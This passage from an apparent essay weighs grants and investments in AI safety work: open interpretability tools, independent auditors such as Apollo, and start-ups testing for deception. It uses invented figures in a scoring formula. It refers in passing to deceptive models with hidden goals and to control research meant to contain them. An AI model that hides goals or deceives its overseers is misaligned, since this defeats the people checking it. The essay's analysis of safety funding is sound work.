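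It is hard to tell how much of this the early grants caused. DeepMind and Anthropic had their own researchers and could have built similar software, though perhaps later and without releasing it. But the grants were small enough to be worthwhile even if they had little effect. Neuronpedia's $2,500, for example, paid for itself if it saved outside researchers a few weeks of work.

### Competition from other safety work

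A grant for detecting hidden goals may compare well with one for debugging tools but still be worse than one for control research, which aims to prevent harm whether or not anyone can find the fault. Open Philanthropy starred both detection and control research as among its favourites. In a hard world, they are partly substitutes, because a reliable way to contain a deceptive model makes it less urgent to detect the deception. The more a funder has spent on one, the lower B should be for the other.

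A funder may be limited by staff time rather than money. Coefficient Giving says its staff's time is the main obstacle to doing more good. Suppose a small interpretability project needs $500,000 and would do 1 unit of good, while a large organisation could use $50 million and would do 20 units. The small project does five times as much good per dollar, but if each grant takes a month to investigate, the large one does 20 times as much good per month of staff time.

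A funder with more money than staff will therefore tend to choose large grants, and may leave excellent small projects unfunded. A donor who knows the field well and has time to talk to researchers could do a lot of good by funding those projects. Manifund makes this argument for letting many individuals make grants, and Neuronpedia is a good example of a project they can find.

Researchers are also scarce. Resolution pays well above usual academic and non-profit salaries, and it recruited from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Those people were already working on alignment, so the grant's benefit is the difference between what they do at Resolution and what they would have done in their old jobs. Higher pay and far more computing could make that difference large, but measuring the benefit by total salaries would exaggerate it.

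### Case 1: an open tool

Suppose a group asks for $1 million to build and maintain a free tool that lets outside researchers examine large models. Using invented figures again, let B be 1 in the easy world and 4 in the hard one. Companies can use the tool too, so let A be 1 in the hard world. If r is 0.7 in the easy world and 0.5 in the hard one, and both worlds are equally likely, the score is

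0.5 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.9.

The replacement rate, r, depends heavily on what the tool does. A grant to write software for tracing features in small models would probably duplicate what Anthropic has already released. If r rose to 0.95 in both worlds, the score would fall to 0.1.

Running a service for studying very large models is a better use of grants, because few universities can afford the computing. Companies have less reason to provide one for researchers who pay little and may publish embarrassing findings. NSF has given Northeastern University $9 million for research that includes building the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that lets American researchers study the internal computations of advanced language models. A philanthropist should check what that platform doesn't cover, such as researchers in other countries or the newest open models, before funding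 a second platform.

A tool also needs somebody to maintain it after its first users have written their papers. Maintenance is dull and hard to publish, so a grant for it may have a lower r than a grant for something new.

### Case 2: an independent auditor

An auditor that looks for hidden faults is worth most in a hard world. Suppose B is 8 there and 0.5 in the easy world, with A at zero. Companies will pay for some audits, so let r be 0.4 in the easy world. In the hard world it is only 0.2, because companies are unlikely to pay for the most demanding investigations. The score is then

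0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 8 × 0.8 = 3.35.

That assumes the auditor gets the access it needs, and Apollo has already complained about limits on access at OpenAI. If limited access cut the benefit in the hard world from 8 to 2, the score would fall to 0.95, and a bigger grant wouldn't raise it much. A funder might do more good by paying for a lawyer to negotiate the auditor's access, or for work on a law that guarantees it.

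Grants also make an auditor less dependent on the companies it examines. Delaney and colleagues warned that outside evaluators might design tests that are too easy if companies prefer to hire evaluators whose tests they can pass. They noted that financial auditors sometimes seem to have been too lenient for the same reason. An auditor with two years of philanthropic funding can lose a client and keep operating, though it still needs some companies to let it see their models.

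The value of funding an auditor can change quickly. Apollo Research started in 2023 with eight people. That year it received $335,000 through Manifund, on top of $2 million from Open Philanthropy and another philanthropic fund. Apollo now has around 40 people, and Manifund estimates that it raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. In 2023, probably nobody else would have replaced the philanthropists' money. A general grant in 2026 would have a much higher r, because investors will now pay for the staff and products they expect to be profitable.

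A philanthropist could still fund the parts of Apollo's work that investors won't, such as a long investigation with no paying client or a detailed public account of what its methods missed. The grant should specify that work, because otherwise Apollo could use it to replace money it would have spent anyway.

### Case 3: an investment in a start-up

A safety-motivated funder can also buy shares in a company that sells interpretability and, unlike with a grant, may get the money back. On its website, the Alignment Project mentions investment from private funders as one form of support for commercial approaches to alignment.

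Suppose the start-up is popular, and ordinary investors would have bought 95% of the shares if the funder hadn't. If B is 1 in the easy world and 3 in the hard one, and A is 1 in the hard world, $1 million invested is worth

0.5 × 1 × 0.05 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) × 0.05 = 0.075.

This is less than a third of the value of the debugging grant. But if the funder gets back 90 cents per dollar on average, the investment costs only $100,000, and the value per $1 million lost is 0.75.

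Now consider a start-up that wants to sell tests for deception, which ordinary investors mostly reject because they doubt anyone will buy them. Let r be 0.3, let B be 0.5 in the easy world and 5 in the hard one, and let A be 0.5 in the hard world. The investment is worth

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (5 − 0.5) × 0.7 = 1.75.

If the funder gets back only 40 cents per dollar, the value per $1 million lost is about 2.9, nearly four times the figure for the popular start-up. The investment does more for safety even though a venture capitalist would consider it worse. A funder who insists on ordinary returns will mostly buy shares that other investors wanted to buy.

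These figures don't account for the delay before the funder gets its money back. A start-up may take ten years to return the money, and until then the funder can't spend it on anything else, even if it thinks the next two years matter most. The start-up could also abandon deception testing for something more profitable, as several interpretability companies have done with their original products. Owning shares gives the funder some influence over that decision, but usually very little if its stake is small.

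Owning shares also creates a conflict of interest. A foundation with a large stake in Goodfire would lose money if independent researchers showed that Goodfire's tools miss hidden goals, and those researchers might be applying to the same foundation for a grant. If the foundation mainly wants Goodfire to test its tools on models with planted faults and publish the failures, it could offer to pay for that work without buying shares.
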